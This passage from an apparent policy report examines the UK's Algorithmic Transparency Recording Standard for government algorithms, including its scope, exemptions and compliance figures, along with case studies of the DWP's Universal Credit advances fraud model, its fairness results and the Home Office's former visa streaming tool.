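The example is just as incomplete on cost. The council expects to save four weeks' work for each of five full-time staff, or 20 weeks of staff time in total. But the example does not give the price of the software, so residents cannot tell whether the council is getting a good deal.

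Z-NET is harder to understand than Y-Admissions because it is a neural network with a proprietary design. The guidance tells teams to complete a separate specification for each model, but the example includes one only for Y-Admissions. The example also describes the council's data as representative because they cover every applicant. That is reasonable for Y-Admissions, but Z-NET was trained on transport and telecommunications data, which the example does not assess.

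Errors in Z-NET could lead to a child losing a school place. Suppose the last place at a popular school goes to a child who lives 24 minutes away, and Z-NET estimates another child's 22-minute journey at 26 minutes. The second child loses the place even if Y-Admissions applies every rule correctly. The council lists inaccurate travel times as a risk. It publishes its definition of travel time and lets families see their own estimates before they apply, so parents who know the journey can query a mistake.

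## The central government mandate: who must publish and who has

Departments have had to complete the template and publish their answers since 6 February 2024. The government defined which organisations and tools the rule covered that December, in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). *Designing transparency for government AI* dates the mandate to 2025, perhaps because most of the practical work started around then, but the policy uses the February 2024 date.

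### Departments first, agencies later

The mandate covers every government department, including non-ministerial departments such as HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) and the Competition and Markets Authority, which senior officials run without a minister in charge. It also covers arm's-length bodies that provide public or front-line services or routinely deal with the public, such as HM Prisons and Probation Service. The government left out other arm's-length bodies because it did not want to burden many small organisations that were unlikely to run relevant tools. It gave the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised ministers on long-term projects, as an example.

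The policy also excludes any organisation that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. The best known are the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

Sixteen ministerial departments and HMRC had to publish records first. The remaining departments and the arm's-length bodies were to follow in a second phase, but the policy gave no dates for it. In July 2025, the Government Digital Service started a campaign to help public bodies identify their tools and write records. Starting with departments made sense for a small central team, but agencies do much of the work that directly affects people, from running prisons to testing drivers.

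Councils, police forces and NHS trusts are outside the mandatory scope. The policy repeats the government's intention to extend the requirement to the wider public sector, but still gives no date. In May 2025, the Government Digital Service described its plans for the following year, and its only example of an extension was to the remaining arm's-length bodies.

### Which tools need a record

A tool needs a record if it significantly influences a decision-making process with public effect or interacts directly with the general public. A chatbot on a government website therefore qualifies even if it makes no decisions, as does a model that scores benefit claims but is never seen by claimants.

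"Significant influence" includes meaningfully assisting or supplementing a decision, for example by scoring cases or sorting them into a queue. The policy is therefore much wider than the data protection rules on solely automated decisions, and a department cannot avoid writing a record by having an official make the final choice.

A process has a public effect if it affects members of the public, for instance their rights, money or eligibility for a programme. This applies whatever their nationality or location, so effects on visa applicants overseas count. Software that processes the text of applications, complaints or consultation replies can also qualify.

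The policy covers operational decisions about particular people, groups or organisations. Models that only inform general policy are usually out of scope. A forecast of how many people will claim a benefit next year would not normally need a record, but a prediction of whether a particular claimant is entitled to it would.

An annex to the policy contrasts different uses of similar technology. The table below gives some of its examples.

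| Technology | Record required | Record not required |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Answers the public's questions on a website | Answers officials' questions about IT problems |
| Text recognition | Digitises paper application forms for a service | Digitises handwritten documents for an archive |
| Facial recognition | Compares a passport applicant's face with one on file | Unlocks an official's work phone |
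| Language model | Summarises consultation replies for the officials who will use them | Summarises meetings for individual civil servants |
| Scheduling | Decides the priority of medical appointments | Sends diary invitations to staff |
| Statistical model | Adds patients to the list of people advised to shield from Covid-19 | Estimates how busy streets are |

The text recognition example shows why the use matters more than the software. If the software reads some styles of handwriting poorly, people who write that way could be less likely to succeed with their applications, while the same mistakes in an archive would mostly inconvenience historians.

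Other examples are harder to apply. Under the annex, software that decides whether two records belong to the same person is out of scope when a department uses it for tasks such as cleaning up a database. But if the software wrongly merges two people's records, one of them could end up with the other's debts. Under the general rule about context, the tool would probably need a record if officials then used the database to make decisions, but an official who read only the annex might miss this. Software that assigns cases to caseworkers according to the cases' complexity is in scope only if an assessment finds that this could affect the decision. The policy does not specify who should carry out the assessment, so presumably the department that owns the tool would do it.

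### When the duty begins and ends

The requirement applies once a tool reaches the beta or pilot phase. For central government, this settles the inconsistency in the guidance about whether pilots need records. Teams can publish earlier. When a team retires a tool that has a record, it should mark the record as "Retired".

Departments can therefore run and abandon experiments before the pilot phase without publishing a record. At a hearing of the Commons Public Accounts Committee in January 2025, the Labour MP Luke Charters asked about A-cubed, a tool meant to help job centre staff steer people into work. The Department for Work and Pensions had scrapped it, although the department had celebrated successful tests of several generative AI "proofs of concept" in its annual report, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). A proof of concept normally tests whether an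 idea can work, so it would usually come before the stage that requires a record. The lack of a record is reasonable if no real cases are involved. It would be less reasonable if staff had tried the tool on actual job seekers, but then the department should probably have called it a pilot.

The policy also covers only tools that an organisation is "currently using", so it does not require records for tools that departments abandoned before the mandate, such as the visa-sorting tool the Home Office stopped using in 2020.

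### Exemptions and the imaginary request

Departments do not have to publish everything that the template asks for. To decide what to leave out, officials imagine that they have written a full internal version of the record and that somebody has asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act. They then treat the public record in the same way as they would treat the request:

- If they would release the full record, they publish all of it.
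- If they would release it with some parts blacked out, they remove those parts or make them less specific.
- If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish no record.

The government expects it to be unusual for a department to publish nothing. In most cases, officials should instead give less detail in the sensitive fields. For example, a department that uses software to look for fraud in grant applications could describe the software's purpose, the human checks and how to appeal, but replace a list of specific databases with "financial and company records".

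If officials withhold a whole field, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" there with a general reason. One of its sample entries gives only "National security" as the reason. The other explains that details of the datasets could help hostile people evade the tool and endanger the country's defence, and that officials weighed the public interest before withholding them. The longer entry is much more useful because readers can consider whether the explanation is plausible and covers everything that is missing.

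The policy is stricter than the Act on cost, because a department cannot leave a field blank on the grounds that the information would be too expensive to find. The Act has a cost limit because anyone can send any number of requests, whereas each tool needs only one record. Privacy is not normally a reason to withhold information either, because a record describes a tool and does not contain personal data.

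Nobody outside the department has to approve an exemption, but a reader who doubts one can request the missing information under the Freedom of Information Act. To withhold it, the department would then have to rely on a specific legal exemption. One advantage of a partly redacted record over no record is that it shows the reader what to ask for.

### Trade secrets and fraudsters

Commercial secrecy is likely to come up often because outside companies supply many of the tools. The relevant exemption is section 43 of the Act. (The policy cites section 23 in one place, apparently by mistake. That section is about the security services.)

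The policy warns departments not to apply this exemption too broadly. The government thinks companies that want to sell tools for use on the public should be comfortable with the openness expected of public bodies, and that departments should make this clear when they invite bids. It also notes that the template mostly covers how a department uses a tool. The technical questions are flexible and cover roughly what many companies already publish in model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's design, uses and limits.

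That is a good answer for new contracts, but it is less helpful for an old contract in which a department promised confidentiality, or where there is only one plausible supplier. Murray (2025) went further in *Public Sector*, a written answer to an MP, stating that suppliers must provide enough information for a record, subject to commercial exemptions. But the instruction about inviting bids matters so much because the mandate binds only public bodies.

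The risk that people will game a tool is a better reason for secrecy, especially for tools that detect fraud. If the public knew that software flagged rent claims above £900 a month, a dishonest claimant could claim £890. The policy acknowledges this risk but recommends describing the data or the system in more general terms and leaving the rest of the record unchanged.

A department can hide the £900 threshold and still publish a lot about how well the tool works. For example, it can disclose how many claims the tool flags, how many of those are genuine and whether its mistakes affect disabled people or one ethnic group more than others. Honest claimants and their MPs would learn a lot from this information, while a fraudster would gain little from knowing that 40 per cent of flagged claims are genuine.

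Even some performance figures may be sensitive. If a department disclosed that its software missed nearly all fraud of a certain kind, it would show fraudsters what to exploit. That is a reason to leave out that figure, or to publish it after fixing the problem, but it does not justify withholding how often the software wrongly flags innocent people.

### Enforcement through the budget

The Government Digital Service asked each organisation to identify which of its tools the policy covers and publish a record for each one. Permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in departments, approved the standard's scope and implementation, which should make the standard harder for their staff to ignore.

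But this arrangement relies on departments to identify the tools that could embarrass them, and on each department's ATRS contact hearing about every tool, including one that a regional office built in a spreadsheet. The policy does not provide for an outside audit of a department's list.

Departments face the strongest check when they ask to spend money. In February 2025 the government added the ATRS to the commitments departments must address under its digital spending controls, as PublicTechnology reported. A team must explain how it is meeting the requirement if its request is rated high on the government's Risk and Importance Framework or has an assurance rating of "control". Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, a team that answers "no" must explain why, but officials will not automatically reject its request.

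In February 2026, Murray described the rule in firmer terms, telling an MP that before a team receives money for a tool within the ATRS's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. This is partly compatible with the guidance, which lets a team show how it plans to publish instead of publishing immediately. But the two accounts differ on whether a team could get the money without making any commitment. Even under Murray's version, the team would only have to promise a record, and neither account covers what happens if it breaks that promise.

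The framework's ratings take account of cost, risk and political priority. PublicTechnology reported that a digital service now counts as a high-risk investment if it costs more than £50 million over its lifetime. A model that scores benefit claims could cost far less, so officials would themselves have to notice the risk to claimants.

Sarah Munby, then the permanent secretary at DSIT, assured the Public Accounts Committee that they would. She called the spending controls the "stick" accompanying the government's guidance, and said they now singled out high-risk AI, such as AI involved in decisions, for closer examination. This should catch some cheap but sensitive tools. However, the controls apply to new spending, so a tool that has been running for years may not be examined until the department wants to replace it or pay for an upgrade.

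No statute penalises a department for failing to publish. Beyond the spending controls, the main pressure comes from Parliament and the press. At the same hearing, Charters asked whether AI tools had access to the sensitive health information in benefit claimants' letters. Munby thought he probably meant "white mail", a tool at the Department for Work and Pensions. She confirmed that it had no record yet and said both departments wanted it to have one. The exchange was possible because the press had already covered the tool, and the ATRS should make that kind of outside discovery unnecessary.

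### From seven records to 157

Compliance was poor when it was first officially measured. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies for its March 2024 report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*. About 32 of them (37 per cent) had deployed AI. Only eight of 32 respondents described themselves as "always or usually compliant" with the ATRS, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*. The repository contained seven records at the time.

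The report came out less than six weeks after the mandate began, so the figures mostly reflect how departments had treated a voluntary standard. The bodies also assessed themselves. Eight considered themselves compliant, which is a little surprising because the whole public sector had published seven records, although a body that used AI only for internal work could fairly have considered itself compliant without publishing anything.

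The number of records has since grown considerably. The monthly averages in the table are approximate because some counts have no exact date.

| Date | Records | Average added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | |
| January 2025 | 33 | 2 to 3 |
| May 2025 | 59 | 8 |
| April 2026 | 125 | 6 |
| 23 November 2026 | 157 | 4 to 5 |

The January 2025 total of 33 records overstates how many central government had published. Computer Weekly reported that ten came from local authorities, which had published them voluntarily two days before the Public Accounts Committee's hearing. After nearly a year of the mandate, departments and their agencies had published 23 records at most. Charters contrasted the total with the hundreds of AI contracts across government. Munby agreed that there should be more records and expected about 20 in February.

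In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether the government spends money well, concluded in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that slow progress on transparency and on standards for AI was jeopardising public trust. It asked DSIT to write within six months about how well departments were complying with the ATRS and what DSIT would do about the gaps. The committee was also "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage to change the wider public sector.

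The government responded formally in July and September 2025, and DSIT's permanent secretary wrote to the committee about the recommendations on 18 November, according to UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government*. Another letter followed in May 2026. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary by Beyond the Vote, a website that follows Parliament, lists several delays, including a framework for buying AI that had slipped from January to September 2026 and guidance on covering AI work in organisations' annual reports that had slipped from June to December. The recommendation on the ATRS was not among the delayed items. Two months after the letter, the prime minister broke up DSIT, so other departments took over the unfinished work.

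In his November 2025 answer, Murray said "over 36" records had been published. The Government Digital Service had already counted 59 that May, so the minister was probably using an old figure.

The government's main target was for departments to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that they met the target, and the Government Digital Service claims the result is a "full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

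That claim is too strong. The target did not cover arm's-length bodies, which run many of those services. It also did not cover tools that departments had overlooked by March 2025 or had started using in the nine months since, a long time for AI. The target was useful for clearing a backlog, but departments could meet it in full without recording new tools.

Publication has slowed since then, from about six records a month to four or five. Departments may have finished their backlogs and now be publishing records as new tools come along. The arm's-length bodies may also be slower, or departments may have lost interest now that the deadline has passed. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

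### What the count leaves out

We can't judge how complete the repository's 157 records are because nobody seems to know how many public sector tools are in scope. In February 2026 Murray told an MP that departments were using a growing number of AI tools but that no single mandatory reporting system counted them all.

The number of AI contracts is not a good substitute. Many contracts are for internal software that needs no record, and a department can build a scoring model without a contract. A single contract for a language model can also support a dozen tools.

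The count also combines very different records. Some come from councils and devolved governments, which do not have to publish. Central government's own records include the Met Office's supercomputer for weather forecasts, a tool that prioritises inspections of MOT garages and one that automatically pays a rebate on some households' energy bills. One missing record for a benefits model could matter far more to the public than ten published records for harmless chatbots.

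Outsiders could roughly estimate how many central government tools are in scope. Suppose researchers searched contract notices and news reports, without looking at the repository, and found 40 tools that were clearly in scope. If 20 of them had records, that would suggest departments had published about half the records they should have. If the repository held 130 central government records, the total number of tools in scope would be around 260. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

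The estimate would work only if tools with records were as likely to turn up in the search as tools without them. That is doubtful, because journalists tend to look for controversial tools, and departments might publish records for those more slowly, or more quickly if an MP has complained. Even so, a rough figure with known weaknesses would be more informative than a count of records with no total to compare it with.

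For now, ministers refer people who want a list of government AI to the ATRS. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, did so when an MP asked which language models the public sector was using, as Murray did in his answer about a register. This is reasonable because the repository is the best public source, but the ATRS was never meant to be a complete inventory of AI. Its rules exclude most internal tools, and the repository doesn't show how well departments follow those rules.

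A claimant who searches the repository for a tool and finds no record therefore cannot tell why. The department may not have such a tool, may consider it out of scope, may not have written the record yet, or may consider the tool too sensitive to confirm that it exists.

The government said much the same about its own knowledge in November 2026, when a minister replied to written question 44419 that it does not track AI models centrally. The Cabinet Office is planning a central repository. To solve the problem, it would need to record each use and whether that use is in the ATRS's scope. A list of models would not give the number of tools, because one model can both summarise internal emails and help assess visa applications. A list confined to AI would also miss simpler algorithms, such as points systems, which the ATRS can cover.

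Outsiders would benefit from such a list even if most of it stayed confidential. If the Cabinet Office published only the number of in-scope tools in each department, anyone could compare it with the number of records. A department with 30 tools and 12 records, for example, would need to explain the difference.

### Do the records increase trust?

A repository could include every tool and still be of little use to the public. The Government Digital Service does not appear to have published the results of its March 2026 evaluation of public understanding and trust, even though the project is meant to promote openness.

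Researchers could analyse published records to check whether they are clear and complete, but this would be a weak way to measure trust. It would be better to show some people a record and others only a short description of the same tool, then ask both groups how the tool works, how they could challenge a decision and how much they trust the tool. Comparing their answers would show what difference the record made.

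Higher trust would not necessarily be a good result. If a record reveals that a department has never tested its model for bias, readers should trust the model less. Munby said something like this at the hearing when she argued that government had to be "demonstrably trustworthy". On that view, the records work if people trust each tool as much as it deserves, and the evaluation should have included some bad tools as well as good ones.

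Jo Bates and Helen Kennedy, who study data and society at the University of Sheffield, were among a group of academics who sent the committee evidence arguing that transparency should put the needs of the public ahead of those of AI developers, Computer Weekly reported. They also wanted members of the public to help decide what information the government releases. The study behind the original template involved the public in this way on a small scale in 2021, before the public had much experience of generative AI.

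The government has also asked for views from abroad. In 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative of governments and experts, studied algorithmic transparency in the public sector. Juan David Gutiérrez of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia led the project, which compared Chile, the European Union and the UK. DSIT then worked with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports the partnership's experts, to review the British standard. Many of the experts from the first project took part.

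While considering their recommendations, DSIT was studying how public sector teams write their records and how to balance openness with protection against cyber attacks, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. DSIT could therefore ask for less technical detail in some fields of a future version of the ATRS, even if it asks for more in others.

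## Benefit fraud: the Universal Credit advances model

One of the fraud tools in the ATRS repository checks requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the tool. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. Anyone who cannot manage until then can ask for some or all of it early and repay it later. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, about £570 each.

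DWP used to check claimants' circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. In the first year and a half after it opened applications online, it suspected about 100,000 fraudulent claims worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). The range is rough because officials multiplied 97,780 suspected cases by an assumed £1,000 or £1,500 per case, as shown in a passage quoted in DWP's data protection impact assessment for the model.

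The machine learning model was one of several controls that followed. DWP has used it since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Other accounts give 2021, probably because they count an earlier trial.

### From request to caseworker

DWP trained the model on past claims with known outcomes. When somebody asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends their claim data to the model, which estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker. The claimant has to provide more evidence, and the caseworker then pays or refuses the advance. Requests that no fraud check flags are approved automatically.

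DWP has not published the threshold or a list of the inputs. The National Audit Office reported that age is the only input that is a protected characteristic, one of the nine traits covered by the Equality Act. DWP includes it because it can affect the size of the advance. (Universal Credit pays less to most people under 25.)

Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model referred the case to them. DWP also gives them some requests with low risk scores, so that they do not assume every case is suspicious. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not decide the Universal Credit claim itself. The caseworkers' decisions are then added to the model's training data.

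So software alone never refuses an advance, but it does determine whose payment stops for a check.

### Equal fraud, unequal checks: an invented example

Suppose 10,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, ask for an advance, and 200 requests in each group are fraudulent. The model has learned that fraudsters often use a new bank account. Many honest people in group B also have new accounts because they moved to the UK recently. The numbers and the rule about bank accounts are invented.

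| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent requests | 200 | 200 |
| Fraudulent requests flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Honest requests flagged | 196 | 588 |
| All requests flagged | 336 (3.4%) | 728 (7.3%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 42% | 19% |

The model has no data on nationality, yet it flags group B more than twice as often as group A. If the caseworkers never make a mistake, they refuse the 140 fraudulent requests in each group and pay all the honest ones, so both groups have the same refusal rate. But 588 honest people in group B have to find evidence and wait for their money, compared with 196 in group A.

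Caseworkers cannot remove that difference by being careful, because the extra check is itself the burden. They also cannot even it out by checking more people in group A, because they never see most of the requests that the model does not flag.

### Whom the model flagged in 2024–25

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If someone had made several requests, analysts picked one at random. For each group, they calculated the share of requests that the model flagged and the share of those flags that were correct. They divided each share by a comparison group's share, so a ratio of 2 means the group's share is twice as large. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

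| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
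| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over is startling, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. Most people in this age group cannot claim Universal Credit unless they have a younger partner or are moving from tax credits.

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are better evidence of a problem. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags were correct much less often. So the share of their requests that the model stopped and a caseworker later approved was more than 2.8 times as high. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for the older groups.

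The result for nationality is harder to interpret. DWP and the National Audit Office both treat it as a sign that the model refers too many non-UK nationals, but a flag was about as likely to be correct for them as for UK nationals (the small difference was not statistically significant). A larger share of non-UK nationals' requests may have been fraudulent, though DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a false request in a foreign national's name need not come from one. Or the fraud rates may have been the same, and the model caught more of the fraud among non-UK nationals while also stopping more honest applicants among them.

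Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much fraud the model missed in each group. DWP's random checks of low-risk requests are meant to monitor missed fraud, but the assessment does not report their results by group. Whichever explanation is right, the model stopped more than twice as many legitimate requests per thousand from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals.

DWP judged the result for couples "good" because both ratios were below 1. This test checks only whether the two ratios fall on the same side of 1. The model flagged couples nearly as often as single claimants, but its flags on couples were correct only about a quarter as often. DWP wanted the model to select each group at a rate consistent with its level of fraud, so this result needs explaining as much as the one for older claimants.

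In all these figures, DWP counted a flag as correct whenever the caseworker refused the advance. A flag on an honest claimant would therefore count as correct if the caseworker refused the advance because the claimant could not produce the right documents.

### Eight characteristics that DWP did not test

Age was the only protected characteristic in the analysis. DWP did not test for differences by disability, race, sex, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, or marriage and civil partnership. Claimants can answer optional equality questions, but DWP uses the answers only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant people have responded. Too few of the people the model flagged had responded.

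The threshold is sensible, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. DWP was also careful not to treat illness as a substitute for disability, or living as a couple as a substitute for marriage. But these limits leave a large gap in testing for discrimination. In evidence that Trendall quotes, Amnesty International argued that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

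DWP could test whether the model flags some groups more often than others. It could ask a random sample of applicants about their ethnicity, sex and disability, follow up those who did not reply, and link the answers to the model's flags. This would require safeguards for the sensitive data and enough flagged people in the sample, but not answers from every claimant. The equality duty requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to fill such gaps in their evidence.

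### Three years from first confirmation to published results

The public first learned of the model from DWP's accounts and a National Audit Office report in July 2022. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* called this the first confirmation that DWP was using machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. The charity, which specialises in challenging public bodies, had already made many freedom of information requests about DWP's automation, but DWP had refused to give details.

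DWP carried out a fairness analysis in early 2024. It said in its annual report that year that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination", but did not publish them. In August, the Public Law Project (2024) sent DWP a formal letter on behalf of another charity, the Work Rights Centre, arguing that the department's automated sorting of requests for advances was unlawful. Such letters normally come before a judicial review.

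The Public Law Project obtained the analysis later that year through a freedom of information request. In the 11-page document, DWP acknowledged statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. But DWP had blacked out the findings on how those characteristics affected the results, Tech Monitor reported, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities were treated worse.

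The Public Accounts Committee asked DWP in January 2025 to share the results, and DWP committed to publishing an analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP briefed the committee's members privately in June and published the new assessment on 17 July. The freedom of information request had produced only the redacted document, but it gave MPs and campaigners something specific to ask about.

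### The ATRS record beside the fairness assessment

DWP published the model's ATRS record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025, about three and a half years after the model went into service and 22 months after the mandate began. In 17 of the record's fields, DWP says only that it has withheld the answer under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime.

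| Subject | ATRS record | Fairness assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Caseworkers decide and do not see the score | Much the same |
| Scale of use | Withheld | No count of flagged requests, but ratios for each group |
| Inputs | "Claim characteristics" | No list |
| Performance | About three times as effective as a random sample | 2.9 times, with a description of the method |
| Sensitive attributes | Link to the fairness assessment | Results for age, nationality, couples and illness |
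| Maintenance | DWP retrains the model if performance falls or disparities appear | DWP has found disparities and will retrain the model |
| Risks | "Minimal concerns" | The same conclusion, with the results that complicate it |
| Appeals | Usual appeal against a payment decision | No appeal route, but claimants can make another request |

Someone who read only the record would learn that the model estimates the probability of fraud and that a person makes the final decision. The record does not include the findings that the model flags non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals and that its flags on older people are less reliable. Those findings are in the assessment, which the record links to several times. The National Audit Office disclosed that age is one of the model's inputs, but this appears in neither document.

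Some of the answers DWP gave are poor. It pasted a paragraph about caseworkers into the field for the model's output. The risks field describes no risks, and the impact assessments field omits the data protection impact assessment that DWP had written. DWP had gone to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

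The performance figure may sound better than it is. If 5 per cent of all requests were fraudulent, only 14.5 per cent of those flagged by a model 2.9 times as effective as random selection would be fraudulent. DWP has not published the actual percentage, either for all requests or for flagged ones, in the assessment or the record.

### Testing the department's defence

DWP's main defence is that a person makes every decision on a flagged request. This protects honest people from automatic refusal, and hiding the score from caseworkers is a good precaution, but human review does not address the unequal burden of the checks. DWP replies that the delay is small, since half of the flagged requests that caseworkers approved were paid within about a day, while unflagged ones were typically paid the same day. That is reassuring about the typical case, but the median does not show how long the longest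 waits were, and these people asked for money because they needed it urgently.

The financial case is weaker. The National Audit Office reported that the model had saved an estimated £4.4 million in three years. DWP's permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, told MPs that it had led caseworkers to reject about 7,000 requests in that time, or roughly £630 saved per rejection. DWP does not know what the model cost, because it cannot separate that from the rest of its data analytics spending. The total was about £70 million over three years, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. If the model accounted for more than about 6 per cent of that total, it cost more than it directly saved.

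In the ATRS record, DWP says the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud. The model may deter some fraudsters, an effect the £4.4 million would not include. But Schofield told MPs that DWP's wider improvements had prevented considerably more fraud than the model had. The fraud estimates are also imprecise, with overlapping ranges of £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and zero to £60 million in 2024–25.

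DWP's last argument is that disclosure would help people cheat, which is the reason it gave for not publishing the 2024 results. But in July 2025 it published results by group without revealing what triggers a flag, so its original refusal looks too broad.

However, results by group could still be of some use to a fraudster. Someone inventing a claimant could see from the tables that people who report an illness are flagged about a third as often as those who do not. Publishing only how often flags are correct would give less away, but it would also have hidden the difference in burden by nationality, since the flags were about equally reliable for both groups.

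DWP could solve much of this problem by publishing each version's results when it replaces that version, because the old ratios are a poorer guide to beating a retrained model. A fraudster who beat the model would still have to get past caseworkers and other fraud checks.

Each of the 17 withheld fields needs its own justification. A fraudster could plainly use a list of inputs, but it is harder to see how the amount of training data or the model's version number would help. The scale of the model's flagging is also only partly secret. The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. Because it cannot have flagged more than 100 per cent of the older group, it flagged at most about 2 per cent of the younger one.

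Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework" when they withhold parts of a record, because the ATRS has no complaints route of its own.

### What auditors and regulators have concluded

In its October 2025 report, the National Audit Office called data analytics a valuable way to tackle fraud and error. It described how the model over-referred older claimants and non-UK nationals and the burden this placed on them, but did not recommend that DWP stop using it. The office's latest report on DWP's finances, *Report on Accounts* (2026), does not mention the model. Overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7 to 8.5 per cent of spending in 2025–26, mainly because fewer people hid earnings. They still came to £6.7 billion, more than 4,000 times the model's average annual saving.

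The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit, examined the model after hearing concerns about discrimination. DWP showed the IMA classified information. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026), the IMA accepted that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and took no further action.

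However, the invented example shows how a model with no data on nationality can still flag one group more often. The IMA also concluded that the EU citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with the published ratio of 2.27, although that figure covers all non-UK nationals, and the classified data, which outsiders cannot check, may have been more specific.

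### Where the model stands, and what DWP is testing next

The model still seems to be in use. DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain it and measure the disparities again, and Trendall reported that an "effectiveness assessment" would give details of the changes. Schofield wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July 2026, and the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) in September.

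In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the figures differed by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Her answer is defensible, because the advances model sends requests to a caseworker for review and any investigation comes later. But she gave no figures and did not mention the model or the published results, so a reader unfamiliar with it could easily conclude that DWP had no such model.

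DWP has been developing four more models. Three look for Universal Credit claimants who have not fully declared self-employed earnings, savings or a partner. The fourth is meant to help find fraud and error in existing claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing a model, probably this one, to choose claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions. If DWP is trying these models on live claims, the mandate requires ATRS records for them during the pilots.

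A wrong flag would have more serious consequences in these reviews, because claimants normally have two weeks to send their evidence and DWP can suspend their Universal Credit if they miss the deadline. DWP has so far used simple rules and some random selection to choose claims for review, and in 2024–25 only 20 per cent of the claims it reviewed were incorrect. A better model could spare many honest people a review.

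## Visas: the 2020 streaming tool and its successor

From 2015 the Home Office used an automated "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green for risk. Unlike DWP's advances model, the tool used nationality as one of its risk factors. The Home Office abandoned it in August 2020, when two campaign groups were about to challenge it in court, and has since published an ATRS record for its replacement.

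### Red, amber and green

An official still decided every application, but the colour determined how much scrutiny it received. In a statement quoted by the immigration news site EIN, the legal non-profit Foxglove compared green to a fast lane and red to a "full digital pat-down".

Some officials apparently treated the colours as advice on the outcome. Neal, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023) that a Home Office manager had told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". The inspectorate had warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool" and that the Home Office's quality checks ignored confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. An official who opens a file marked red may look harder for reasons to refuse,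 and can often find one in an application with a dozen supporting documents.

According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that automatically got a red rating. Such a list could be lawful. The Equality Act normally forbids public bodies to treat people worse because of their nationality, but ministers can authorise it in immigration work, and an authorisation was in force at the time. It allowed officials to scrutinise applicants of some nationalities more closely, but not to refuse them because of their nationality.

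### How refusals can lead to more refusals

The campaigners objected to what they called a feedback loop. In a statement reported by the technology site DIGIT, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) said that visa and enforcement statistics helped decide which countries stayed on the list, and that being on the list made refusal more likely.

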